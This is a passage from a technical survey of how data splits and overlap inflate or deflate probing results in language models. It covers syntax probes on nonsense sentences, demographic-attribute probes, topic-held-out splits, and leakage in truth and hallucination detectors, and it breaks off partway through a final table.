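GPT-2 scored 0.580 on the nonsense sentences. Linking each word to the next one scores 0.584.

These baselines do so well partly because the task is simple. If we ignore the direction and type of each link, a five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees (nⁿ⁻² for n words, by Cayley's formula), and some are much more common than others. Including a direction and one of 36 types for each link raises the number to just over a billion. Maudslay and Cotterell argue that even a nearly perfect score on the simpler task wouldn't show a deep understanding of syntax.

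They conclude that the probes use cues from meaning, and that researchers shouldn't cite such probes as evidence about syntax. They draw no conclusion about BERT, because the drop may be due to a weakness of the probes, which were never trained on nonsense. They didn't have enough invented words to train the probes on it.

### Is nonsense a fair test?

A probe could lose accuracy on this unnatural input even if it had not relied on meaning. Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) note in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* that the models had probably never encountered these invented words. If so, the models' vectors for them may be worse.

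Invented words also remove some grammatical information along with meaning. English speakers know that "give" can take two objects and "sleep" takes none, which helps them parse a sentence, but they have no such knowledge about an invented verb. The drop may also be partly due to Maudslay and Cotterell using only the first piece's vector when a model split a word into pieces. Models tend to split unfamiliar words more often, so the probe would have received more vectors of word fragments in the nonsense test.

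Nonsense can also be built from real words, as in Chomsky's "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously". Arps and colleagues replaced a third or two thirds of the words in the Penn Treebank with others that occur in the same grammatical contexts. They trained the probes on nonsense as well as testing them on it, which Maudslay and Cotterell could not do. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy in per cent, with its lead over an untrained BERT in brackets.

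| Task | Ordinary text | One third replaced | Two thirds replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest phrase containing two given words | 84.4 (26.5) | 78.9 (26.2) | 73.7 (25.2) |
| Position of a word in its phrase | 95.9 (27.3) | 92.7 (25.6) | 90.2 (21.2) |
| Position in the phrase and type of phrase | 90.7 (38.7) | 86.1 (33.4) | 81.5 (31.3) |

Accuracy falls by 6 to 11 points when two thirds of the words change, but most of the lead over the untrained network remains. Some of the loss may come from broken grammar. One altered sentence begins "Tata Helpern s chairman plus Elsevier Ohls", and no probe should be expected to parse it well.

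Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, tried to fix this with rules for each of five languages. The English rules, for example, turn "an apple" into "a bicycle" and not "an bicycle". In small samples, raters judged 73 to 87% of the new sentences grammatical, compared with at most 36% for the older method from *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. Arps and colleagues trained the probes on ordinary text and tested them on the nonsense sentences, as Maudslay and Cotterell had done.

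Arps and colleagues measured the percentage of words for which the probe finds both the right parent and the right type of link. This percentage fell by 3.1 to 8.3 points on multilingual BERT, depending on the language, and by 6.0 to 13.5 points on mGPT, a multilingual model that reads only from left to right. Arabic had the largest drop in both models. The English score on multilingual BERT fell from 67.9% to 63.8%. Arps and colleagues conclude that the probe learns syntax independently of meaning, since it keeps most of its accuracy.

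On English sentences from the same treebank, the probes lost about four points with real words and 15 with invented ones. The comparison is rough because the probes, models and measures differ, but it suggests that much of the drop on invented words has to do with their strangeness rather than their lack of meaning.

Real words bring word overlap back. The replacements come from the treebank, so the probe may have trained on many of them. Each replacement also fills a grammatical role that it has filled elsewhere, so a probe that has memorized a word's usual role will often be right. Consistent with this, scores for the type of link fell less than scores for finding the parent, which is harder to predict from the word alone. Invented words rule out such recall but probably make probes look worse than they are, whereas nonsense made of real words probably makes them look better.

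*Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) describes a similar trade-off in training language models, between text that resembles what people learn from and strictly controlled text.

### Distance and nonsense in larger models

Later studies of larger models suggest that nonsense weakens their handling of grammar but doesn't destroy it. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) compares how models handle hierarchical grammars, like those of human languages, and artificial grammars based on linear word order. The models did better on the hierarchical grammars. This advantage was significantly smaller with invented words, but it persisted across models.

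Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, studied which sentences cause errors in the structural probe and in a newer variant that also predicts the direction and type of each syntactic link. They trained both probes on ordinary English with vectors from Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large. How predictable a word was in its context hardly affected accuracy. They expect the probes to be more accurate on nonsense than on long or deeply nested links, but the surprising words in ordinary text are real words, and invented ones could be harder.

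The distance between subject and verb mattered much more. In "The mouse quickly and silently moves", the adverbs separate the subject from its verb, and a distance of only three words lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the probe often linked the verb to "cat" as well as to "mouse", and it produced more wrong trees than right ones. It made this mistake more often when the nearer noun agreed with the verb in number.

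Accuracy also fell as links got deeper in the tree, but the distance between the linked words had a stronger effect. Diego-Simón and colleagues separated the two effects with sentences such as "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves". The innermost pair, "fox protects", is the deepest in the tree, but its words are adjacent. The probes did better on inner pairs than on outer ones.

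Unlike the extrapolation probes of Kunz and Kuhlmann, these probes had long links in their training data, but they still did badly on them. One reason may be that most links in ordinary text join neighbouring words, so training on such text resembles a mild version of the arc-length split. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest training probes on controlled sentences with more long links. They also point out that the errors may come partly from the models, which may not represent every sentence's structure correctly, or may represent it in a form that no linear probe can read.

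## Holding out authors, topics and whole corpora

Grouped splits here keep all texts from one author, topic or corpus on the same side of the split. They matter most when the property belongs to a whole text, such as its author's age, because a probe can then rely on style and subject matter even if the training and test sets share no probed words.

### Age and gender in vectors trained to hide them

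A system that screens job applications should ignore the applicant's age, gender and race, even if the writing hints at them. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested a training method meant to remove such information from a network's vectors.

Their networks had simple tasks: to predict whether a tweet had contained a positive or negative emoji, or whether it had mentioned another user. An encoder h turned the tweet x into a vector, and a classifier c predicted the answer y from it. A second classifier, the adversary, tried to predict the protected attribute z from the same vector. The encoder and c were trained to minimise

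L(c(h(x)), y) − λ·L(adv(h(x)), z)

where L is the prediction error and λ sets the adversary's weight. This favours vectors that are useful for the main task but useless to the adversary.

Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new probe of the same design as the adversary. The table shows the probe's accuracy in per cent, where guessing gives 50. The last column shows how many points the adversary's accuracy was above or below 50.

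| Main task | Attribute | Probe, ordinary training | Probe, adversarial training | Adversary's distance from 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 1.0 |
| Mention | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 3.9 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 0.5 |
| Mention | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 0.4 |

The adversary's accuracy ended up close to chance, but a newly trained probe still recovered some of the information. Stronger adversaries and groups of adversaries reduced how much could be recovered but did not eliminate it. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that adversarial training helps but that nobody should rely on it to remove an attribute completely.

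### The same probes on new samples

The age and gender data came from only 436 Twitter users, with up to 1,000 tweets each. A probe could therefore have learned habits peculiar to these people. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, repeated the experiment with Elazar as a co-author. They distinguish three kinds of correlation that a probe might use:

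- **Prevalent** correlations hold in most contexts. The phrase "as a mother" suggests a female author almost anywhere.
- **Sample-specific** correlations hold within one domain or collection. "Bling" might suggest one age group in reviews of accessories and another in film reviews.
- **Accidental** correlations arise by chance in a finite dataset and have no real connection to the attribute.

Barrett and colleagues set aside 10,000 tweets whose authors did not appear in the training data. They also tested the probes, without retraining, on other collections. The table gives accuracy in per cent for encoders with ordinary and adversarial training.

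| Test data | Age, ordinary | Age, adversarial | Gender, ordinary | Gender, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Twitter sample | 67.86 | 53.45 | 56.79 | 53.74 |
| New Twitter sample, 100 authors | – | – | 50.92 | 52.57 |
| Another Twitter dataset | – | – | 51.63 | 50.74 |
| Blogs | 50.63 | 55.12 | 50.85 | 49.95 |
| Hotel reviews | 51.03 | 50.26 | 50.44 | 49.28 |
| Other social media | 50.32 | 50.16 | 50.34 | 48.34 |

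Separating authors was not enough to expose the problem. In the first row, all four probes beat guessing on new authors. They lost most of that advantage only when the whole sample changed.

The comparison with the new 100-author sample is the most informative for gender, because Barrett and colleagues collected it in the same way as the original. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 56.79% to 50.92%. There is no such comparison for age. Accuracy for age fell sharply from 67.86% when testing moved to blogs, reviews and other social media, so either the change of domain or the change of sample could explain the drop.

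The 67.86% is puzzling because it is higher than the 59.4% in the original study, and even higher than the 64.8% that Elazar and Goldberg reached by training a network directly to predict age. The choice of test authors may be partly responsible. At the average number of tweets per person, 10,000 tweets would come from fewer than 30 people, and a few authors whose ages are unusually easy to predict could raise the score considerably.

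Probe accuracy also differed from 50% on some new samples. With the adversarially trained encoder, it was 55.12% for age on blogs, higher than with the ordinary encoder, and 52.57% for gender on the 100-author sample. Barrett and colleagues suggest that adversarial training acted as a regulariser in the gender case, making the network fit its training sample less closely. These exceptions are hard to reconcile with their statement that the probes rely only on sample-specific patterns.

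### What the failed transfer leaves open

Barrett and colleagues object to the method of testing. They say their results do not show whether the datasets are biased, whether other models trained on them would be, or whether adversarial training is a good way to remove bias. They also do not dispute Elazar and Goldberg's main claim that adversarial training sometimes fails to remove an attribute.

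However, their results don't justify their further conclusion that the detected biases would not affect the model's decisions on new samples. Their probe learned one way to read age from the vectors, and that way mostly failed elsewhere. The vectors for blogs might still contain age information in another form, which a probe trained on blogs could find. The encoder had also learned only from tweets, so its vectors for longer texts may have been poor.

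They also tried to check the probe's capacity, using tweets with shuffled age and gender labels. Scores stayed near 50%, which they take as evidence that the models are not overly expressive. But their tables list the shuffled data only as a test set, and a probe trained on real labels must score about 50% on random ones, however much it can memorise. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks avoid this problem by using the random labels for training as well as testing.

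Barrett and colleagues also did not retest race. Elazar and Goldberg had tried their race probe on 166,000 more tweets, where it scored 59.7%, slightly better than the original 56.0%. The probe is unlikely to have relied on recognising individual authors, since the corpus has 2.8 million users. But the race labels were predicted partly from the users' words, so the probe may have detected dialect.

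### User attributes in chatbot conversations

Similar questions arise with large language models. Chen and colleagues (2024) reported that probes on Llama-2-Chat identified a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94 to 98% accuracy. They used synthetic conversations in which GPT-3.5 or Llama-2-Chat played users with a given attribute.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on only the word and character sequences in those conversations. It scored 92 to 98%, about as well as the probes. Garg then trained it on conversations from one model and tested it on conversations from the other:

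| Attribute | Published probe | Text only, both sources mixed | Text only, Llama-2-Chat to Llama-2-Chat | Text only, GPT-3.5 to Llama-2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Cross-source scores are lower than mixed scores, and Garg attributes part of the drop to the writing style of the model that generated the conversations. For gender, though, the classifier does almost as badly when it both trains and tests on Llama-2-Chat conversations, probably because they contain weaker clues about gender. For age and status, changing the source does lower the score by five to seven points.

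These results are for the text classifier, and the probes might transfer better or worse. Garg also points out that the role-players were supposed to reveal the attribute, so the data can't show whether Llama-2-Chat has an internal model of its user.

Probing is much harder on real conversations. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using conversations from people who had reported their own attributes. The best macro F1 (the unweighted average of F1 across groups) was about 0.4 with all groups included. It rose to about 0.7 in balanced comparisons of two groups, which were often far apart, such as users aged 18 to 24 and those over 55.

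Most probes still beat the baselines, but they may have done so partly by detecting what people talked about. For example, younger users were more likely to discuss looking for a job, so a probe for age could do better than chance by detecting that topic. Participants also contributed several conversations each, about 5 on average in one dataset and 22 in the other. A probe can benefit from recognising the person unless the split keeps all of each participant's conversations on the same side.

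### Holding out a topic

Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024), in *Dive into the Chasm*, measured the effect of shared topics directly, using 25,492 arguments about eight topics, including gun control and nuclear energy. They trained linear probes to predict parts of speech, dependency relations, named entity types, and each argument's stance on its topic (for, against or neutral).

The in-topic split mixes all eight topics at random, while the cross-topic split tests only on topics absent from training. Both have the same number of training and test examples, which avoids the size differences common with word-disjoint splits. The table shows macro F1, multiplied by 100 and averaged over seven pretrained networks and one set of static embeddings.

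| Task | In-topic | Cross-topic | Gap | Unseen items, in-topic | Unseen items, cross-topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 65.9 | 65.4 | 0.5 | 14% | 19% |
| Dependency relation | 29.3 | 28.1 | 1.2 | 15% | 22% |
| Named entity | 46.3 | 41.8 | 4.5 | 35% | 49% |
| Stance | 52.9 | 41.9 | 11.0 | – | – |

Stance scores drop by far the most. Random guessing among three labels scores about 33, so roughly half of the probes' advantage over guessing depends on having seen the topic. This makes sense because a phrase like "background checks" may help identify an argument for gun control but not one for nuclear power.

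Waldis and colleagues attribute the gaps mainly to topic-specific vocabulary and conclude that the gaps are larger for tasks involving meaning than for tasks involving grammar. The named-entity result is weaker support for this than it looks, because more than half of the sums of money in the data belong to one topic, and holding that topic out removes most examples of this label from the probe's training data. With DeBERTa, F1 on sums of money falls from 96.5 to 0. Because macro F1 weights the 17 entity labels equally, this label alone accounts for 5.7 points of DeBERTa's 6.4-point loss. With ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, it accounts for 2.3 of the 2.8 points lost.

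A second dataset, of tweets about five financial topics, supports the same conclusion. The average gap there was only 0.9 points for named entities but still 9.5 for stance.

### Does pretraining affect the gap?

The gap varied between models. Averaged over the four tasks, it was 1.0 point for ELECTRA, which is trained to spot replaced words, and 5.6 points for GPT-2. Waldis and colleagues suggest that varied training objectives and certain architectural choices make vectors more robust. They don't claim to have shown causation, since the models also differ in their training data and in other ways.

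The ranking was not very stable either. On the financial tweets, ALBERT's gap grew from 4.6 to 7.0 points, while RoBERTa's shrank from 4.5 to 1.4. ELECTRA did well on both datasets, but the evidence for most of the other differences is weak.

A cleaner comparison is between two versions of Pythia, a 12-billion-parameter language model, one trained on the original text and the other on the same text with duplicates removed. Removing duplicates reduced the average gap from 8.8 to 6.2 points, mostly because the gap for stance shrank. But the gap for named entities grew from 6.8 to 8.7 points.

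Larger models had larger gaps between in-topic and cross-topic scores overall. On stance, Llama 2 13B scored 66.8 in-topic and ALBERT scored 54.8, but across topics Llama 2 13B scored 44.2 and ALBERT 45.9. A researcher who used only the random split would have concluded that the larger model represents stance much better.

Waldis and colleagues also tried removing information about topic from the vectors. They measured how closely a word w is tied to any one topic t:

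r(w) = maxₜ log[o(w, t) / o(w, not t)]

o(w, t) is the count of w in topic t divided by the count of all other tokens in that topic, and o(w, not t) is the same ratio for the remaining topics. They sorted words into low, medium and high values of r, trained a linear model to predict the group, and removed the directions the model used.

This lowered static embeddings' scores by up to 34.6 points on parts of speech, but raised the score of BART, another pretrained network, by 3.2 points on dependency labelling. Waldis and colleagues interpret a large loss as dependence on topic-specific vocabulary. But their medium group contains many function words, such as "as", "on" and "how", and their high group contains many nouns, such as "marijuana" and "uranium". Removing the distinction between the groups therefore probably also removes some information about part of speech.

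### Language proficiency across nine corpora

Holding out a whole corpus can change the authors, topics, language and labelling method at once. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) held out whole corpora from a set of 6,049 essays by language learners, drawn from nine corpora in seven languages. Each essay had a proficiency level on the European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2. The researchers merged the two highest levels, leaving five.

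They trained linear and non-linear probes on seven embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors, with 0.3 to 8 billion parameters. Their main measure was quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which compares the probe's levels with the human ones:

QWK = 1 − [Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ] / [Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ]

Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays with human level i and predicted level j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if human and predicted levels were unrelated but each level were just as common. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. An error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one.

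The baseline used only essay length, average sentence length and average word length.

| Evaluation | Average probe QWK | Baseline QWK | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.587 | 0.446 | 0.141 |
| Whole corpus held out | 0.379 | 0.336 | 0.043 |

The probes lost 0.208 QWK. The baseline, which has no access to words or vectors, lost 0.110, about half as much. Some of the drop may come from the measure, since QWK tends to be lower when the test essays cover few levels, as they do in some single corpora. The probes' lead over the baseline also shrank by more than two thirds, which is more telling than either loss.

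Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan think essay topic is one reason. Examiners often set different tasks for different levels. Beginners might write to a friend about a holiday, while advanced learners discuss a social problem. A probe could learn to associate holidays with A2 and social problems with C1 without measuring how well anyone writes. This works under a random split, where the same tasks appear in the training and test sets, but may fail on a corpus with other tasks.

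The corpus an essay comes from is another clue to its level. In the Italian corpus, 96% of the essays are A2 or B1, so a probe that recognises Italian can make a good guess at the level. In one of the English corpora, all but one of the 488 essays are B1 or higher, and all of them answer the same question.

The experiment can't separate these explanations because five of the seven languages each appear in only one corpus, so holding out that corpus also removes the language from the training data. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan also mention a 2026 study by Chi and colleagues, whose probes for essay scores reached a QWK of about 0.67 when tested on new essay questions. All those essays came from similar groups of American students. This suggests that a new topic alone need not lower a probe's performance much, although the two studies predict different kinds of score.

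The title is also a little stronger than the results. Linear regression probes on E5-Large, one of the smaller models, averaged 0.446 across layers on held-out corpora, compared with 0.336 for the baseline. So some information about proficiency seems to transfer, and more from some models than from others.

### Grammaticality probes that transfer

Probes for whether a sentence is grammatical have generalized better. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested probes on datasets and grammatical phenomena other than those they were trained on. Excluding tests within a single phenomenon lowered the proportion of successful probes by only 4.06% on average at the point where the error appears, and by 2.20% at the end of the sentence.

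Probes were still more accurate when trained and tested on the same phenomenon than when tested on a different one, on average by 14.0% at the point of the error and 6.6% at the end of the sentence. They therefore learned something specific to each phenomenon as well as something more general, and the general part was easier to find once the model had read the whole sentence.

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) went further and held out whole languages. Probes trained on English were generally better at identifying grammatical sentences in other languages than a method based on the model's sentence probabilities. English word forms can't account for much of that success, since few of them occur in the other languages. Probes trained on languages other than English transferred less well.

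## Splitting by person, question and statement pair in truth and hallucination probes

Many probes on large language models predict whether a statement is true or whether the model's own answer is correct. Researchers often call probes that judge answers hallucination detectors, where a hallucination is a fluent answer that is false or unsupported. The datasets for these probes repeat names, questions and sentence templates much more than ordinary text does. A random split can make a probe look better or worse than it is, depending on how the labels are distributed within each repeated name, question or template.

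### Supplied answers and the model's own answers

Some researchers supply the answers themselves. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) uses 400 items from each of four datasets, mostly questions with one correct and one wrong answer. Aiersilan ran each question and answer through a model, took the vector of the last answer token at every layer, and trained linear and multilayer probes to tell correct answers from wrong ones. At the best layer, the linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.904 to 1.000 on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

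Pairing the answers means each question occurs once with each label, so a probe can't predict the label from the topic alone. Templates serve the same purpose in statements about capitals or chemical symbols, where the true and false versions differ in a single word.

Other researchers let the model answer and then label its answers right or wrong. They often sample several answers to each question, or ask several questions about each person or document, to get more labelled examples with little extra work. The labels are then rarely balanced within a question. A model that has learned the capital of Peru will get it right almost every time, so a probe can often predict the label just by recognising the question.

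### Ten answers to the same question

Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, compared a random split of answers with a grouped split that keeps all the answers to a question together. They sampled ten answers to each question from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B and labelled each answer by its similarity to reference answers.

If 75% of the answers go to training at random, a question avoids appearing on both sides only if all ten of its answers land on the same side. The probability that it appears on both is

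1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.944

Sharma and colleagues counted the actual share in two datasets and found it was 92.6 to 95.7%. The two splits have almost the same numbers of training and test answers, so a reader can't tell from the sizes which split a study used.

They tested three detectors. HARP applies a small neural network to part of each last-layer vector. ACT-ViT treats the vectors from many layers and tokens as a kind of image. Their own detector, LOTUS, compresses vectors from nine middle layers into 896 numbers and classifies them with a vote among 200 decision trees. The table shows AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B's answers.

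| Dataset | HARP: random / grouped | ACT-ViT: random / grouped | LOTUS: random / grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.810 / 0.677 | 0.829 / 0.791 | 0.911 / 0.793 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.852 / 0.775 | 0.876 / 0.854 | 0.940 / 0.878 |
| TriviaQA | 0.925 / 0.888 | 0.936 / 0.928 | 0.941 / 0.917 |
| TyDiQA | 0.918 / 0.799 | 0.868 / 0.828 | 0.947 / 0.879 |

Every score is higher under the random split, by amounts ranging from less than one point to more than 13. The split also changes which detector scores higher on TyDiQA, where HARP beats ACT-ViT by about five points under the random split but trails it by about three under the grouped split. HARP's released code uses the random split, so questions that appear in both the training and test sets probably raise its published scores somewhat.

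Part of the gain may be specific to how Sharma and colleagues built their data. They train only on questions the model answered correctly at least once, and add the questions it never got right to the test set. If the random split's test set also includes those questions, as the nearly equal sizes suggest, a detector could do well just by separating familiar questions from unfamiliar ones, because familiar questions have some correct answers and most unfamiliar ones have none.

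A grouped split stops a detector from reusing labels it memorized for particular questions, but the detector can still learn what difficult questions look like. Sharma and colleagues therefore compute a within-question AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a wrong answer above a correct answer to the same question. A detector that gives all ten answers to a question the same score gets 0.5, however well it separates easy questions from hard ones. On TruthfulQA, with the grouped split and Qwen2.5-7B, HARP scored 0.775 on ordinary AUROC but 0.678 within questions, and LOTUS scored 0.878 but 0.821 within questions. On TyDiQA both scored slightly higher within questions, so they must also have learned something about the answers themselves.

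Sharing a document seems to matter less than sharing a question. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) trained linear probes to detect wrong answers to questions about company filings. One dataset had 1,138 questions on 278 documents, about four per document, and a random split raised AUROC by at most 0.03. This is plausible because a model can read one figure in a filing correctly and miscalculate another.

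Such leaks are easy to introduce by accident. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that one inflated the results of an earlier paper on the same model and of its own early drafts. Each source item had produced several rows of data, and the random split had put rows from the same item on both sides. The final version splits by question and checks in code that no question has answers on both sides.

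### Several questions about the same scientist

The same scientists appear in multiple questions in ScientistQA, a dataset that Hu, Tong and colleagues built for *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) to test whether models use facts they know. They paired scientists with similar Wikipedia profiles and had Gemini write a description that fits both, followed by one fact that rules out one of them. For example, a description might fit both Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein until it adds that this physicist did not formulate special relativity. The model sees the description and both names, and has to choose one. The dataset has 2,925 such questions, each with two separate factual questions to check whether the model knows the deciding facts.

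*When the Wrong Key Wins* compares a random split of these questions with one grouped by person. The multilayer probe follows Aiersilan's design and predicts whether the model chose correctly. The paper's own detector instead finds the keyword in the description that most affects the model's preference between the two scientists, removes it, and measures how the preference changes. A logistic regression then uses these changes and some compressed vectors to predict whether the original answer was right.

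The table gives AUROC for both methods. "Known" means questions for which the model knew both deciding facts.

| Model | Questions | Probe: random | Probe: grouped | Keyword removal: random | Keyword removal: grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Known | 0.904 | 0.765 | 0.917 | 0.908 |
| Llama | All | 0.808 | 0.626 | 0.819 | 0.794 |
| Mistral | Known | 0.867 | 0.681 | 0.846 | 0.824 |
| Mistral | All | 0.788 | 0.585 | 0.789 | 0.739 |
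| Qwen | Known | 0.863 | 0.713 | 0.887 | 0.861 |
| Qwen | All | 0.783 | 0.565 | 0.768 | 0.720 |

The probe loses 14 to 22 points under the grouped split, while keyword removal loses one to five. With a random split, the two methods look about equally good, and the probe is ahead on Mistral's known questions. With the grouped split, keyword removal leads by 14 to 17 points in every case, and the probe for Qwen does only a little better than guessing on the full set of questions.

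Recognising people helps the probe only if error rates differ between them. Hu and colleagues found signs of this in other models. In all eight configurations they tested, errors were less common when at least one of the two scientists was among the most famous 1%. For DeepSeek's non-reasoning model, the error rate was 27.8% in those cases and 38.4% in the rest. The probe should also be able to identify the person easily, because it reads the vector at the end of the answer, which is a scientist's name.

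The evaluation method changed along with the split. The paper reports that the grouped scores come from five-fold cross-validation, in which a probe trained on four folds scores the questions in the fifth, while the random scores come from single held-out test sets. Combining predictions from five separately trained probes can lower AUROC if their scores are on different scales. But keyword removal went through the same change in evaluation and lost little, so this change probably accounts for only a small part of the probe's drop.

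The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. The text lists the probe's grouped score on Llama's known questions as 0.730, which would make the drop even larger. It also describes the Mistral and Qwen comparisons as incomplete, although the table includes both. The Llama result is therefore the safest of the three to rely on, and the probe's score on it drops by at least 14 points whichever figure is right.

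Grouping by person is also harder when every question involves two people. If questions are grouped by only one of them, the other can appear in both the training and test sets, and the grouped scores would still be somewhat too high.

### Why a separated pair can push accuracy below chance

Overlap raised probe accuracy in these experiments because examples that shared a question or a person tended to share a label. When the two statements in a pair are built to have opposite labels, overlap lowers accuracy instead.

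Suppose a dataset contains hundreds of pairs like "Oslo is in Norway" (true) and "Oslo is in Chile" (false), and a random split puts 80% of the statements in training. About 80% of the test statements then have their partner in training. A probe that gives each test statement the label of its nearest neighbour in training will get all of these wrong, because the nearest neighbour is the partner, which has the opposite label. If the probe guesses on the other 20%, its accuracy is 0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 50% = 10%.

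A linear probe can fall into the same trap. Write the vectors of a pair as s + d and s − d, where s is what the two statements have in common and d is half the difference between them. With weights w and a constant b, the probe's scores are

w·s + w·d + b and w·s − w·d + b

If both statements are in the training set, w·s can't separate them, so the probe has to use w·d. If only the true one is in the training set, the probe can also fit it by raising w·s, which raises the false one's score by the same amount. The probe then labels the false statement true unless w·d is large enough to outweigh this increase. Vectors with many dimensions make the problem worse, because a probe with more weights than training examples can usually make a separate adjustment for each pair.

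This happened with NQ-Swap, a dataset of questions and passages in which another name of the same type replaces the correct answer. Each example also has a version with the original passage. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* trained a linear probe to distinguish the two versions using 852 vectors from Qwen2.5-7B. The probe's accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244 under a random split by row and 0.56 when both versions of each example were kept on the same side of the split.

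The clean score shows that the probe could find little at layer 8, which is probably why the shared part of the vectors dominated there. At the best layer, accuracy under the clean split was about 0.88. So the leak lowers scores most at layers where the two versions are hard to tell apart, which distorts comparisons between layers. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* concludes that accuracy under a leaky split is no use for choosing a layer.

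However, the leak may not have changed the choice of layer. The original procedure picked layer 20 using the leaky split, and layer 20 also beats layer 28 on the clean split, with an average accuracy of 0.88 compared with 0.82. But layer 20 was a poor choice for the paper's real purpose, detecting when a model corrects an altered year in a text instead of copying it. On that task the probe had an AUROC of 0.63 at layer 20 and 0.98 at layer 28. Fixing the split made the accuracies trustworthy, but accuracy on NQ-Swap was still a bad guide to which layer would work on the other task.

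### City statements and a network with shuffled weights

The same kind of problem had come up in a forum discussion in January 2024. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, asked whether language models encode arbitrary combinations of features, such as whether exactly one of two things is true of a text. Some experiments used two sets of 1,500 statements about which country a city is in, with the statements in one set negated. Marks trained linear probes on 80% of each set and tested them on the remaining 20%.

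As a control, Marks repeated the experiments on a copy of LLaMA-2-13B with shuffled weights. Shuffling destroys the information the model learned about cities, so a truth probe should have scored about 50%. Some probes scored clearly lower, and a reader asked how that was possible, since a probe with no useful signal can still predict the more common label every time.

Marks suggested that the probes had learned accidental links between words and labels. For example, a dataset might have ten statements about India, five true and five false. If the training set gets all five true ones and three of the false ones, the probe may learn that "India" goes with true. The two statements left for the test are then both false. Whenever the full set is balanced, a surplus of true statements in the training data means an equal surplus of false ones in the test data.

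The strength of this effect depends on how many statements share the word. If exactly half of n statements are true, the correlation between the labels of any two of them is

ρ = −1/(n − 1)

For a pair, ρ is −1, so knowing one label reveals the other. For ten statements about India, ρ is only about −0.11, and two of them have the same label four times in nine. One such group would hardly matter, but a probe can pick up many of these weak correlations. The probe here had 5,120 weights and about 2,400 training statements, so it could fit nearly any pattern. For ten answers to a question that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong, ρ is close to +1, which is why the detectors that Sharma and colleagues tested gained from the overlap.

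In the discussion, Marks accepted that the 80/20 split had made the training and test sets dependent on each other. Marks then reran the experiment on 10,000 texts generated by a LLaMA model. Each text ended with a likely or an unlikely next token, then "true" or "false", then "banana" or "shed", and the probes had to predict which of the two options appeared in each position. Marks treated this mainly as a check that accuracies far below 50% don't occur with a larger dataset. But the new texts also had no balanced groups of statements about the same country, so we can't tell from the rerun whether the larger size or the new design solved the problem.

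Another suggestion was to draw both the training and test sets from the full data with replacement, so that a statement can be picked more than once. A surplus of true statements about India in the training set then doesn't predict the balance of true and false statements about India in the test set. But some statements will land in both sets, so the probe can score higher by memorizing them. Keeping all statements about a country in the same set avoids both problems, though it leaves fewer independent groups to test on.

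### Testing on an unseen generator

Some results hold up when researchers remove the overlap. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) built a hallucination detector for systems in which a language model answers questions from retrieved documents. Most hallucination probes use the vectors of the model that wrote the answer, which are unavailable if the company that runs it keeps its internals private. This detector instead runs the documents, the question and the finished answer through a second model, the observer. The researchers average the observer's middle-layer vectors over the words of the answer and train a logistic regression to predict whether any part of the answer is unsupported by the documents.

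The probes were trained on 15,090 answers from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people have marked unsupported passages. The answers come from six language models, which the paper calls generators. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894 on the test set across four observers.

All six generators also appear in the training data, so this doesn't show that the probe would work on a new one. Leaving one generator out of training and evaluating on its answers isn't enough to test that, because RAGTruth gives each of its 2,514 contexts to all six generators. If GPT-4's answers were held out, the probe would still train on five other answers to the same questions from the same documents. It could learn which contexts tend to cause errors and score well on GPT-4's answers without generalizing to new generators.

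Rathmayr and colleagues therefore tried three designs. In the first two, they compared a probe trained without the generator to one trained with it, so a negative change means that leaving the generator out lowered AUROC. Keeping the training size equal also displaces some of the other generators' answers, so in the third they kept the generator in training and measured only the effect of that displacement.

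| Design | What it controls for | Average change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the generator, keep the training size equal | Amount of training data | +0.002 to +0.004, depending on the observer |
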